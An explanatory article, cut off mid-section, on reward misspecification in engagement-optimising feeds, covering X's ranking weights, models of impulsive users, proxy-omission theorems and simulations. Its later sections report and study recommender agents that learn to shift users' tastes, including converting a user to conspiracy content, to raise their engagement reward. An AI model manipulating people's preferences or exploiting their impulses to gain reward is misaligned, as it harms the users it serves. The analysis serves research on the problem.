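# Reward misspecification in engagement-optimising systems, and the reward designs that reduce it

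## Engagement as a reward and what it is meant to measure

Engagement is people's observable use of a digital service, such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and messages sent. Firms that run social media feeds, learning apps and chatbots record these responses, and many build software that chooses what to show or say next in order to increase them. The practice rests on the assumption that people engage with what serves them, which is often true. When it isn't, the software can do exactly what its builders asked and still leave its users worse off or the firm poorer. Machine-learning researchers call this reward misspecification, which means that the behaviour that earns the most reward is not what the designer or the user wanted.

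### Agents, rewards and feeds

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent chooses actions according to a rule called its policy, and training aims to make a number called the reward as large as possible over time. For example, a hypothetical language app sets ten exercises a day and earns one point per correct answer. An easy batch earns 9 points, while a hard batch earns 5 but teaches the learner something that adds half a point on every later day.

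Whether the hard batch is worth setting depends on how much the agent values future points. Designers set this with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A point one day ahead counts as γ, a point two days ahead as γ², and so on. One hard batch loses the agent 4 points now and gains it 0.5 × γ/(1 − γ) points over all the days that follow. With the same learner and the same reward, the agent does best with easy batches at γ = 0.8, where the later gain is 2 points, and with the hard batch at γ = 0.95, where it is 9.5 points.

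A bandit is a simpler learning method that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which gives the most reward, without planning ahead. In the language app, it would try each batch a few times, get roughly 9 points for the easy exercises and roughly 5 for the others, and from then on always choose the easy ones.

Most feed rankers are short-sighted in the same way, although few firms would describe a ranker as an agent. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They describe the core of a typical ranking formula as a weighted sum of predicted reactions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments on top. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published a working example. In the documentation released with its code, X (2026) lists fifteen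 actions that a model predicts for each viewer and each post, and gives the rule for combining them:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

In August 2026 X added the weights themselves. Antipov (2026) reported them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, and a selection follows.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
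| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take each action, not a count of past actions, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as many readers thought. The average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like, so without a very large weight, reports would have almost no effect on the sum.

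To illustrate the weights with invented probabilities, suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo, a 0.2% chance of replying and a 0.05% chance of pressing "not interested". The photo scores 0.050 + 0.010 − 0.022, or about 0.038. A provocative political post with a 2% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested" scores 0.010 + 0.150 − 0.043, or about 0.117. The political post scores about three times as high as the photo, although the viewer is only a fifth as likely to like it. If its chance of "not interested" rises to 0.3%, its score falls to 0.030 and the photo ranks higher. X's formula therefore includes signals of displeasure that can reverse a ranking, which makes it more than a crude count of activity.

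In the terms above, the ranker's policy is to show the posts with the highest scores, and the weights act as its reward. The sum includes only the viewer's reaction to the post being scored. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August release, the code also contains a true bandit. This optional mode, which X ships switched off, tries out posts that few people have seen and chooses among them by their likely like rates.

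### An example with two items

A simple example illustrates the basic difficulty. Suppose a feed can show one of two items, A or B. Users click A with probability 0.30, and 20% of those who click are satisfied. They click B with probability 0.20, and 60% of those who click are satisfied.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per showing | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Satisfied clicks per showing | 0.06 | 0.12 |
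| Disappointed clicks per showing | 0.24 | 0.08 |

A bandit that receives one point per click will settle on option A, even though option B satisfies twice as many people. More data will only reinforce this choice, because A does get more clicks.

The example also shows when clicks are a good guide. If A satisfied more than 40% of those who clicked it, A would have both more clicks and more satisfied users. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure, and it only has to rank the options correctly. Engagement fails as a proxy when the share of it that reflects satisfaction varies between items by enough to outweigh the difference in engagement. How often this happens in real feeds is an empirical question.

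Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, give everyday reasons why the share of engagement that reflects value would vary. People reply to a post because it made them angry, click an item to find out more about it, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. The researchers propose treating value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and every click, reply or repost as evidence about it. The system then ranks items by the probability that the user values them, given everything the user did. To identify the hidden variable, they used Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that a user who presses it on a tweet almost certainly does not value that tweet. In the model fitted to data from millions of users, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click.

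The model's weak point is the button it uses as an anchor, because that choice determines what "value" means. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that a different anchor would give a somewhat different meaning. They also chose not to judge the result by engagement figures, since that would assume that engagement measures value, which is the point in dispute.

### Wrong quantity, short horizon, conflicting interests

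When a feed shows A but its users would have been better off with B, at least three different things may have gone wrong, and people who argue about engagement often fail to distinguish them.

The firm may be rewarding the wrong quantity. It wants satisfied users but rewards clicks because they are easy to count, so it gets clicks. X's engineers seem to have had a similar problem with replies. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest public code by a user named Mick, reported in early December 2026 that the code has labels for posts that fish for replies, and a stated rule that predicted replies to such posts earn nothing. The public code is missing one last switch, so the rule may not be live. The weight of 5 was evidently not meant to reward replies that a post fished for.

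A firm may also reward the right quantity over too short a time. This can happen without anyone choosing it, because "the platform maximises X" has several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues separate four: company-wide goals such as revenue or daily users; team goals, which firms check over six to twelve months against a group of users who never got the new features; the experiments that decide whether to launch a change, which usually run for one or two weeks; and the predictions inside the ranking formula. A firm can therefore care about results over a year but still choose which changes to launch from two weeks of data.

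Two company records in the same paper show short-term and long-term effects going in opposite directions. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was growing relative to a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some of its quality terms from the feed ranking for a random group of users. Their activity was higher on most measures after a month, with impressions up by around 0.4%, but lower after two years. Judging either change at the end of the usual launch window would have led to the wrong conclusion, even by the company's own standards.

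Both cases show that the feed that produces the most activity over years can differ from the one that produces the most over weeks. This matters to a firm that depends on activity, but neither case proves that users were better off. Cunningham and colleagues also report that platforms have no agreed method for finding the weights that would maximise long-term retention, meaning whether users come back after weeks or months. Experiments long enough to identify those weights are too costly to run for more than a few combinations, and estimates from ordinary usage data have biases that are hard to remove. Even a firm that wanted only retention would therefore have to choose its weights partly by guesswork.

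The remaining possibility is that the firm's interest differs from the user's. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those represent attention they can sell, which makes the feeds good for advertisers first and users second. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models this interest as an "engagement learner", a platform whose payoff is the sum of the ratings it infers from users' behaviour. Under the model's assumptions, such a platform gets a higher payoff if a group of users agrees to rate items more highly than they truly like them, so inflated engagement is not an error by the platform's own measure.

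A reward that picks A may be correctly specified for a firm in that position. Measuring the wrong quantity or using too short a horizon is misspecification from the firm's own standpoint, so a firm that discovers either problem has a reason to fix it. A conflict of interest is misspecification only from the user's standpoint, and better measurement alone won't remove it. A rough test is whether the firm would change the reward if it knew all the consequences. The answer can depend on circumstances. The firm also wants B if disappointed clickers leave for a rival, but not if it earns money per click and its users have no alternative.

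### What counts as the user's real goal

The two-item example relied on the word "satisfied" without defining it. Researchers define it in at least four ways, and a system can serve people well by one definition and badly by another.

The simplest way to define user value is by what people do. Economists call this revealed preference, and it assumes that a person who keeps choosing something wants it. On a strict version, engagement can hardly diverge from user value, because it is the evidence for that value. But people act in different ways, and their actions can conflict. They follow some accounts and quarrel with others, watch a video to the end and then press "not interested", or use an app every night for a month and then delete it. On this definition, engagement diverges from user value when increasing one behaviour, typically a quick one, reduces another that takes more thought or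 effort.

The obvious alternative is to ask people what they want, which yields their stated preferences. An engagement reward diverges from these when it favours items that users say they would rather not see. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), 715 X users completed a survey that scored them on 19 basic human values, and the researchers compared each person's answers with a feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed chosen by the algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. Users also engaged more with content they disagreed with, which would explain the result even if X did not intend it. However, a values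 questionnaire does not ask users whether they want to see a particular post, and a person may disagree with a post and still be glad to have read it.

A quick survey answer can also differ from a considered judgement, so some writers prefer to ask what people endorse on reflection. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines long-term user value as users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences. It names two signs that a platform is failing them: meaningful numbers of users regret their time on it, or report a loss of self-control. Someone might click on gossip every evening, tell a survey that they'd like less of it, and conclude after some thought that ten minutes a day is fine but an hour is not. On this reading, divergence means that users would choose a different policy for the system if they understood how it was affecting their days. This reading is probably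 the closest of the four to what people mean by "what I really want", but it is also the hardest to observe.

Bandit researchers use "regret" to mean the reward an algorithm misses by not always picking the best option. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) instead uses the word for what the user loses by following the recommendation. In the example above, a system that always shows A has zero regret in the bandit sense, measured in clicks, but its users lose 0.06 satisfied clicks at every showing.

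Finally, one can set aside the user's opinion and use an outside measure, such as a test taken without help some weeks after practice, hours of sleep, or a well-being scale. Divergence then means that the reward goes up while the outcome stays flat or gets worse, as when the language app's learners answer more and more exercises correctly but speak no better. Neither the platform nor the user's mood at the moment of clicking can easily distort an outside measure. It suits learning, where people arrive with a goal that can be tested, far better than entertainment. A null result can mislead, however. Cunningham and colleagues note that ranking changes seldom shift satisfaction, well-being or polarisation by enough for a typical experiment to detect, so finding no harm may only mean that the experiment was too small.

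### The charge of paternalism

One objection to ranking by anything other than behaviour is that designers have no right to overrule users' choices, for example by deciding that an adult who spends an evening watching fishing videos would, if calmer and better informed, rather have watched a documentary. Stated preferences can be aspirational, and designers usually learn about reflective preferences through someone else's inferences, which that person's own tastes can easily influence. Behaviour is also often a reasonable guide. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantial but uneven gains for consumers over a plain bestseller list. The review also cites work by Anwar and Hardt on recommenders that exploit the gap between what tempts people and what serves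 them, a gap that formal models represent as two selves inside one user.

The usual reply is that a designer who relies only on behaviour is still making a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much each behaviour counts. Someone at X decided that a predicted reply should count ten times as much as a predicted like. According to Mick, bookmarks currently count for nothing there, whereas platform staff who met with Cunningham and colleagues named bookmarking as one of the actions that matter more for long-term user retention. Following an account and shouting at a stranger both reveal preferences, and the designer has to choose which the feed will favour. Milli and colleagues therefore treat the choice of objective as a normative question for the designer, which no amount of engagement data can answer.

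That reply seems right that no reward is neutral, but it doesn't follow that a designer's guess about someone's better judgement is a better guide than what the person actually did. How much the designer overrides the user depends largely on who chose the standard. A learner who signs up for a driving-theory test has chosen the outside measure herself, so an app that withholds easy questions to improve her chance of passing overrides very little. A feed that demotes celebrity gossip because its owner has read a study on well-being overrides rather more. The Knight-Georgetown Institute would let people set their own preferences through controls where possible, and it treats those settings as the most robust evidence of long-term value. But only a fraction of users ever use the controls, so someone still has to guess what the rest would prefer.

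## Mathematical models of when engagement and user value separate

Researchers can't directly observe whether a user found an evening of videos worthwhile, so arguments about what behaviour reveals tend to go unresolved. A mathematical model avoids this problem by assuming what the user wants and then working out how an engagement reward would affect them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host takes the empty bowl as a request for more and refills it. The guest finishes that too, then goes home wishing they had eaten less. Like the host, the owners of the platform in the model mean well. They want happy users but can see only how long people stay, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour, not from a conflict of interest.

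### Two selves in one session

The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. A session is a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Four numbers describe it:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self still wants more.
- W is what the time spent on one item would have been worth elsewhere.
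- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item grips the impulsive self, so that the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The researchers call this moreishness.

Every session has a part that the user wants. It contains one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Each item gives the user value v and takes time worth W, so this part is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

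Once the reflective self has had enough, the user leaves as soon as an item fails to grip the impulsive self. At least one unwanted item follows with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which averages p/(1 − p) items. They bring the user nothing and cost W each. Putting the wanted and unwanted items together gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

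In this model, utility measures user value. Unwanted items lower utility but lengthen the session, and the platform observes only session length. The user's reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking the user's weak self-control into account. If expected utility is below zero, the user stays away and session length drops to zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With no moreishness (p = 0), the average session lasts 5 items and gives the user a utility of 5. If the platform picks more moreish content and nothing else changes, each item added to the average session lowers utility by 1. At p = 5/6, the average session lasts 10 items and utility is zero, and if p rises any further, the user quits.

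However, gripping content is often more enjoyable too. Suppose instead that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The table compares the two feeds.

| Moreishness p | Session length | Utility if v stays at 2 | Utility if v = 2 + 0.8p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| about 0.9 | 13.6 | (user has quit) | 0 |

When value rises with moreishness, the user is best off at p = 0.5, and eliminating moreishness would reduce this user's utility by one unit. Up to p = 0.5, optimising for engagement also makes the user better off. Between 0.5 and 0.75, further optimisation reduces the user's utility, but the user is still better off than with the original feed. Beyond 0.75, the user would have preferred the original feed.

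In both feeds, sessions get longer for as long as the user keeps returning, so an engagement reward is highest just before the user would stop, when they gain nothing from the feed. To the platform's operators, this would look like steady success until the heaviest users suddenly deleted their accounts.

### What session lengths hide, and what other data can show

At every level of moreishness, the two feeds in the table have the same session length as long as both keep their users. A team that raised p from 0 to 0.5 and saw sessions grow from 5 items to 6 could not tell whether it had made users better or worse off.

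More detailed session records don't fix this, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, not only the average. For example, two feeds can both have v = 4 and W = 1, but people mostly stay on the first because they want to (p = 0.5, q = 0.8) and on the second because they are hooked (p = 0.8, q = 0.5). Sessions average 6 items on both, with the same mix of short and long ones, but a visit is worth 14 on the first feed and 2 on the second.

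A survey after each session would distinguish feeds where people stay by choice from feeds where they are hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that utility eventually rises with session length if q exceeds p, and eventually falls if p exceeds q. By their formula, a ten-item session is worth 23.7 on average where people stay by choice, and 0.3 where they are hooked. A platform needs far fewer survey answers to identify which kind of feed it has than to rank every item. It could also ask people how much time they had meant to spend, since the gap between intended and actual time reflects moreishness. Minimising that gap would be a poor reward, though, because people who never open the app have no extra time to regret.

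The number of users is also informative. As moreishness rises, the users with the best alternative uses of their time leave first, so average session length among those who remain can go up while the audience shrinks.

Design changes can also serve as a test. Mixing content from different sources averages their values of p, q and v, so a reminder to take a break acts like an item with no value and no moreishness. If every tenth item in the compulsive feed above (v = 2, p = 5/6) is a break, session length falls from 10 to about 8.6 and utility rises from 0 to 1.4. In a feed with no moreishness, the same breaks lower the user's utility by about half a unit. If many people leave right after a break, they were probably staying against their better judgement.

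A field experiment shows how this test can go wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that showed a random group of users clips of celebrities urging them to go to sleep. The platform raised these clips in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase outlasted the campaign by weeks. The recommender had evidently learned from the clips which users liked celebrity videos, and it continued to show those users more of them.

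The researchers describe this as the system correcting its mistaken estimate of users' true preferences. Their evidence is that people watched more. Under the two-selves model, that could equally mean the recommender had found content that was harder to resist but no more valuable to them.

### Popular and niche tastes

Engagement can also mislead when users never do anything they regret. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that offers two items per visit. Users pick whichever option they value most, including doing something else, and a random term represents their mood that day. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth a lot to a few users and −1 to the rest, with an average of zero. For example, if 1% of users are fans of a niche item, it is worth 99 to each of them.

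On the first visit, the platform doesn't know which users are fans. Showing two popular items gives an 84% chance that the user picks something. Replacing one with a niche item cuts this to 76% for the 99% who aren't fans and raises it to nearly 100% for the fans, so engagement falls overall. But the fans' enjoyment adds about 1 to the average user's utility, which was 1.86 before. Engagement counts every choice equally, however much the user enjoys the item, so it misses almost all of this gain. When fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows anyone a niche item.

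The researchers' alternative, PEAR, starts by offering one popular and one niche item. It keeps offering the niche item as long as the user's choices don't lower the estimated chance that they are a fan below its starting value. When fans are very rare, a single visit in which the user ignores the niche item is enough to end the trial. Someone who isn't a fan ignores it 91% of the time, so the trial slightly reduces engagement for an average of about 1.1 visits per person. The table compares PEAR with showing only popular items, in the limit of very rare fans. The columns range from a platform that ignores future visits (a discount factor γ of 0) to a very patient one.

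| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −10.6% | −1.2% | −0.12% | −0.011% |
| Utility | +29.3% | +51.1% | +53.4% | +53.7% |

A patient platform can therefore come close to maximising both engagement and user utility. Besbes and colleagues prove that as γ approaches 1, user utility under PEAR approaches that of an oracle that knew each user's taste from the start, while the engagement PEAR gives up approaches zero. But a patient platform that maximises engagement alone still shows only popular items, because they earn slightly more engagement. To raise user utility, it has to accept a loss of a hundredth of a per cent of engagement.

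Two features of the model make the result look better than a real platform could expect. First, the fans' enjoyment grows in exact proportion to their rarity, so the total enjoyment at stake does not shrink however few fans there are. Second, the model has only one niche. With hundreds, the platform would have to repeat the trial for each, and the figure of 1.1 visits would no longer hold. However, a simpler policy that uses no prior information about the spread of tastes produced the same pattern in simulations, as long as few people liked the niche items.

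PEAR also relies on showing more than one item at a time, and a longer menu has a drawback if users have an impulsive self. If each item independently has probability p of catching the impulsive self, the chance that at least one of d items does so is 1 − (1 − p)^d. At p = 0.1, that is 10% for one item but 65% for ten. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), which scores items by how tempting and how enriching they are, also finds that an extra option can leave the user worse off by drawing them away from a better one. Kleinberg and colleagues found that maximising engagement usually leads to a longer menu than is best for the user, but they also constructed a counterexample in which a longer menu makes the user choosier, so the user stays for less time and enjoys it more.

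### Rewards that leave something out

Economists studied the same difficulty in wages long before anyone trained a recommender. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' scores on tests of basic skills, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. In their model, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to:

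B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort that one extra unit of measured effort displaces. With B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 2, the expression is 0.5 if each extra unit displaces a quarter of a unit, and zero if it displaces half a unit. If measured effort increases unmeasured effort instead, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be larger than it would be for the measured task alone.

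Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a home contractor who can move effort freely between punctuality, which the client can measure, and care, which the client can't. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to shift all their effort to it. This works only if contractors do some careful work without extra pay. A designer can't rely on a learning agent to do the same under a constant reward. The fraction applies more directly, because a feed designer also needs to know whether raising the measured quantity helps or harms the unmeasured ones.

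*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies agents whose reward omits something the designer values. Its example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are expensive to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

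For example, using invented numbers, suppose the feed starts with revenue and quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16, and that no attribute can fall below zero. As the agent shifts resources to revenue and quality, the two rewarded attributes, total utility first rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. An evaluation at that point would make the project look successful. But the reward is only 10 and can still increase, so the agent continues until revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and the others are zero. Total utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

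Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any reward that increases in some of the attributes that determine utility and ignores at least one can push utility below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one ignored attribute must have a low enough lower limit.

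The second condition probably matters most for feeds, because users can leave. In the two-selves model, the option to quit keeps their utility from falling below zero, so maximising engagement eliminates their gain but does not leave them worse off than if they had quit. People who are affected without being users have no comparable protection, and neither does community well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either holding the omitted attributes constant or continuing to revise the reward. In the example, the designers would reward revenue and quality while those are scarce, then stop or change the reward when all four attributes reach 5. Improvement is guaranteed only if the agent moves slowly enough for people to react and does not waste resources.

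Real engagement measures rarely ignore an attribute, since even a crude click count responds a little to quality. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that the philosopher Neth objected for this reason in 2026 that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had covered too narrow a class of proxies. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which a reward can be disastrous even though it depends on every attribute.

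They also prove that in a world with finitely many states, none of which people regard as perfect, a proxy can be wrong about a single state and still lead to the worst possible outcome. Their example is a railway controller that values three switch settings correctly but gives the highest score to the fourth, which causes a crash. The theorem proves that such a proxy exists, not that training is likely to produce it, and it assumes unlimited optimisation, which is far more than a feed does when it reorders a few hundred posts.

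### Users who try to steer the algorithm

Many people deliberately train their feeds, for example by scrolling quickly past things they don't want to see again. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks when this works. In the paper's model, the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, the impulsive self decides for how long, and the algorithm maximises total engagement. For example, a user might want calm music while working but also be a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Once one of those songs comes on, the user listens for a long time, so the algorithm can increase engagement by playing more of them.

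Refusing the singer's songs costs the user some enjoyment now and pays off only later, when the algorithm has switched to calm music. Let r(b) be the reward from calm music and r(a) the smaller reward from the singer. If the algorithm's estimate of who is listening favours the singer strongly enough, refusing is worthwhile only for users who look further ahead than:

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

If calm music is worth 1 to the user and the singer is worth 0.5, the user has to plan over more than 2 steps to pass up the singer. If the singer is worth 0.8, the user has to plan over more than 5 steps, and at 0.95 more than 20, although at 0.95 the user loses little by listening to the singer. People with shorter horizons keep listening, and the algorithm continues to classify them as fans.

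A small, deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes steering easier because it gives users a way to communicate other than refusing things they half enjoy. If the singer is worth 0.8 and holds the user's attention twice as long as calm music does, a click that lowers the user's payoff by 0.05 cuts the required horizon from 5 steps to 3.25. X's "not interested" button is such a signal, so its large negative weight makes sense in this model.

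Shirali extends the argument to chatbots. A system that maximises the length of chats may not distinguish an engineer who wants a quick answer from a student who gains from a long conversation. The calculation assumes, in users' favour, that they know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm understands their strategy.

### When engagement is a good proxy

In the two-selves model, the most engaging content can differ from the most useful for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less per item. The second can happen without any lapse of self-control. Suppose a short tutorial course has v = 3 and q = 0.5, a padded one has v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, W = 1, and neither is moreish. People watch 2 videos of the short course and gain 4. They watch 5 videos of the padded one, because it takes longer to teach them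 what they came to learn, and gain 2.5.

If neither problem is serious, engagement works well. Suppose that no available content has moreishness above α, and that the value per item always lies within β of some typical value v₀. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a platform that maximises engagement then costs its users at most:

2β × (session length on the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α and β both 0.05, v₀ = 2 and sessions of 5 items on the best feed, the loss is at most about 0.6 out of a possible 5. If α is 0.5, the maximum loss rises to about 2.6, or about half of what the user could have gained. In their conference poster, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the most-viewed calculus tutorial might be the best one, whereas clickbait can get many views despite having little value.

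Knowing users' tastes also helps. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, models a recommender that suggests a user's favourite title when it can identify it and a popular one when it can't. Greater accuracy raises engagement in this model because some people who would otherwise watch nothing will watch their favourite when they see it. Besbes and colleagues found a conflict between engagement and niche tastes because their platform had to give something up to learn who the fans were. When a platform already knows this, matching people to what they like serves both engagement and niche tastes. However, the Netflix model doesn't include an impulsive self, so it can't show whether people were glad they watched.

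Whether engagement and user value separate also depends on what produces the highest scores. A recommender picks the top scorers from a huge number of items, and these may score highly because of either exceptional quality or exceptional error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often each produces extreme values. If true quality does so more often than error, strong optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, strong optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. For clicks, the outcome depends on whether the most-clicked headline in a million is more likely to belong to a superb article or to very effective clickbait, which could easily differ between a library of lectures and an open video platform.

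### How far the assumptions hold

The two-selves model treats each item as an independent draw from the same pool, but real feeds usually put their strongest items first, and episodes of a serial depend on one another. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that sessions are short compared with the pool, so the pool's quality hardly changes during a visit. They also tried a version in which enjoyment fades steadily instead of ending at a random moment. If the first item is worth 2 and each later one is worth 10% less than the one before, a user with no impulsive self should stop after seven items. Moreishness still keeps people past their stopping point in that version, so the main result doesn't depend on how interest runs out.

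The assumption that content stays fixed is weaker, because creators respond to whatever the ranking rewards. In the model in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), creators facing an engagement-based ranking add tricks until users gain nothing from the content. If all users are alike and items start with some positive value to them, users would be better off with random recommendations. With two kinds of user, either engagement-based ranking or random recommendations can be better for users. Engagement could therefore track quality well when a platform starts optimising for it, but badly a year later as creators adapt.

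Users' tastes also change over time. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that habits contribute to overuse, but their model doesn't include habits or agents that earn more reward by changing what their users want. A feed that looks harmless over one session could have a higher p after six months of use.

The model is probably too optimistic because it assumes that users foresee their lapses, and this foresight is what makes them leave when utility falls below zero. In the example with v = 2 and q = 0.8, a user who believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 expects a visit of 6 items worth 4 units, but stays for 14 items and ends up 4 units worse off than if they had never opened the app. While the false belief lasts, an engagement reward keeps increasing with p beyond 5/6. People do learn from experience, and the model requires them only to judge whether visits are worthwhile overall,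 not to know p. But a platform may change its content faster than users can learn.

Finally, the model assumes without argument that the reflective self is the real one. *Recommendation and Temptation* uses the same idea to answer the charge of paternalism. It argues that the designer is choosing which of the user's selves to serve, and that the planning self would choose a system that serves it. That is a fair answer for someone who has asked for help with a habit, but a weaker one for someone who meant to read a novel after work, watched two hours of silly videos instead and slept well. A survey might record the evening as a lapse, and the formula would subtract every video after the first few, even if watching them was the rest the person needed.

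## What agents learn when simulated users supply the reward

The models in the previous section derive the feed that would maximise engagement and mostly assume that the platform finds it. Researchers can test that assumption by writing a program that simulates a user and training an agent on it. They set the simulated user's preferences, so they can compare how well the agent serves those preferences with the reward it earns. If the agent serves the user badly, then the reward permits that behaviour and ordinary training can find it. Simulation can't show how often this happens to real people, because the researchers decide how many simulated users are vulnerable and in what way.

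*Machine Love* (2023) simulates people who wander around a grid looking for places that meet their needs, such as the need to belong. Places that attract a lot of attention do not always satisfy the need well. When the grid evolved to increase flourishing, engagement rose too, because people spent more time meeting their needs and less time wandering. When it evolved to increase engagement, both rose at first, but flourishing fell as the grid filled up with places that attracted people looking for company and gave them little of it. The blind search that evolved the grid produced the same rise and fall that the two-selves model predicts.

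### Why planning ahead can make a wrong reward worse

The people in the grid kept the same needs throughout, but an agent that deals with someone for months may change what that person wants. If the reward depends on those wants, the agent can increase its reward by changing them. An induced preference shift is a change in a user's tastes caused by what a system shows them. Every recommender causes some of these shifts, and some are welcome.

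Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the incentive with a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one earns the agent −100, because Bob hates it. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each one after that earns +100. Suppose that leaving him alone earns 0. An agent that plans one step ahead leaves him alone, and an agent that plans two steps ahead breaks even. With three steps or more, converting Bob is the best policy. With a discount factor γ, the total is:

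−100 + 100 × γ/(1 − γ)

This is positive whenever γ is above 0.5, and an agent that gives serious weight to next month has a γ far above 0.5.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a user has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the agent could ever get without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change, whether or not the user would have agreed to it. This is because the gain continues indefinitely and eventually outweighs any reward lost at first.

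However, planning ahead can also remove bad incentives. Clickbait earns a click today but makes people trust the feed less, so they click less later. An agent that considers only the next click always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it, and this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon helps only when the harm eventually reduces the reward. Bob, a contented conspiracy theorist, clicks more than ever, so planning further ahead only increases the reward the agent expects from him.

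### A recommender that moved its users' tastes

An earlier simulation, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), had already let recommenders act on this incentive. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and items that point the same way are worth more to that user. At each of ten steps, the recommender shows a selection of items and the user picks one, with some randomness. The user's taste then drifts towards whatever the feed seems likely to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose convenient preferences. The simulation also makes users more predictable in two regions of the circle, where they are therefore easier to please, so a recommender gains by moving people there.

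One recommender learned to maximise engagement at the next step only, and another learned to maximise it over the whole session. The whole-session recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and made those tastes more alike. The next-step recommender moved them in the same direction but less far, so an agent can shift users' tastes even if it doesn't plan ahead.

To discourage such shifts, the researchers compare users' current tastes with a set of "safe" tastes:

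penalty = sum over steps of (item's value under current tastes − its value under safe tastes)

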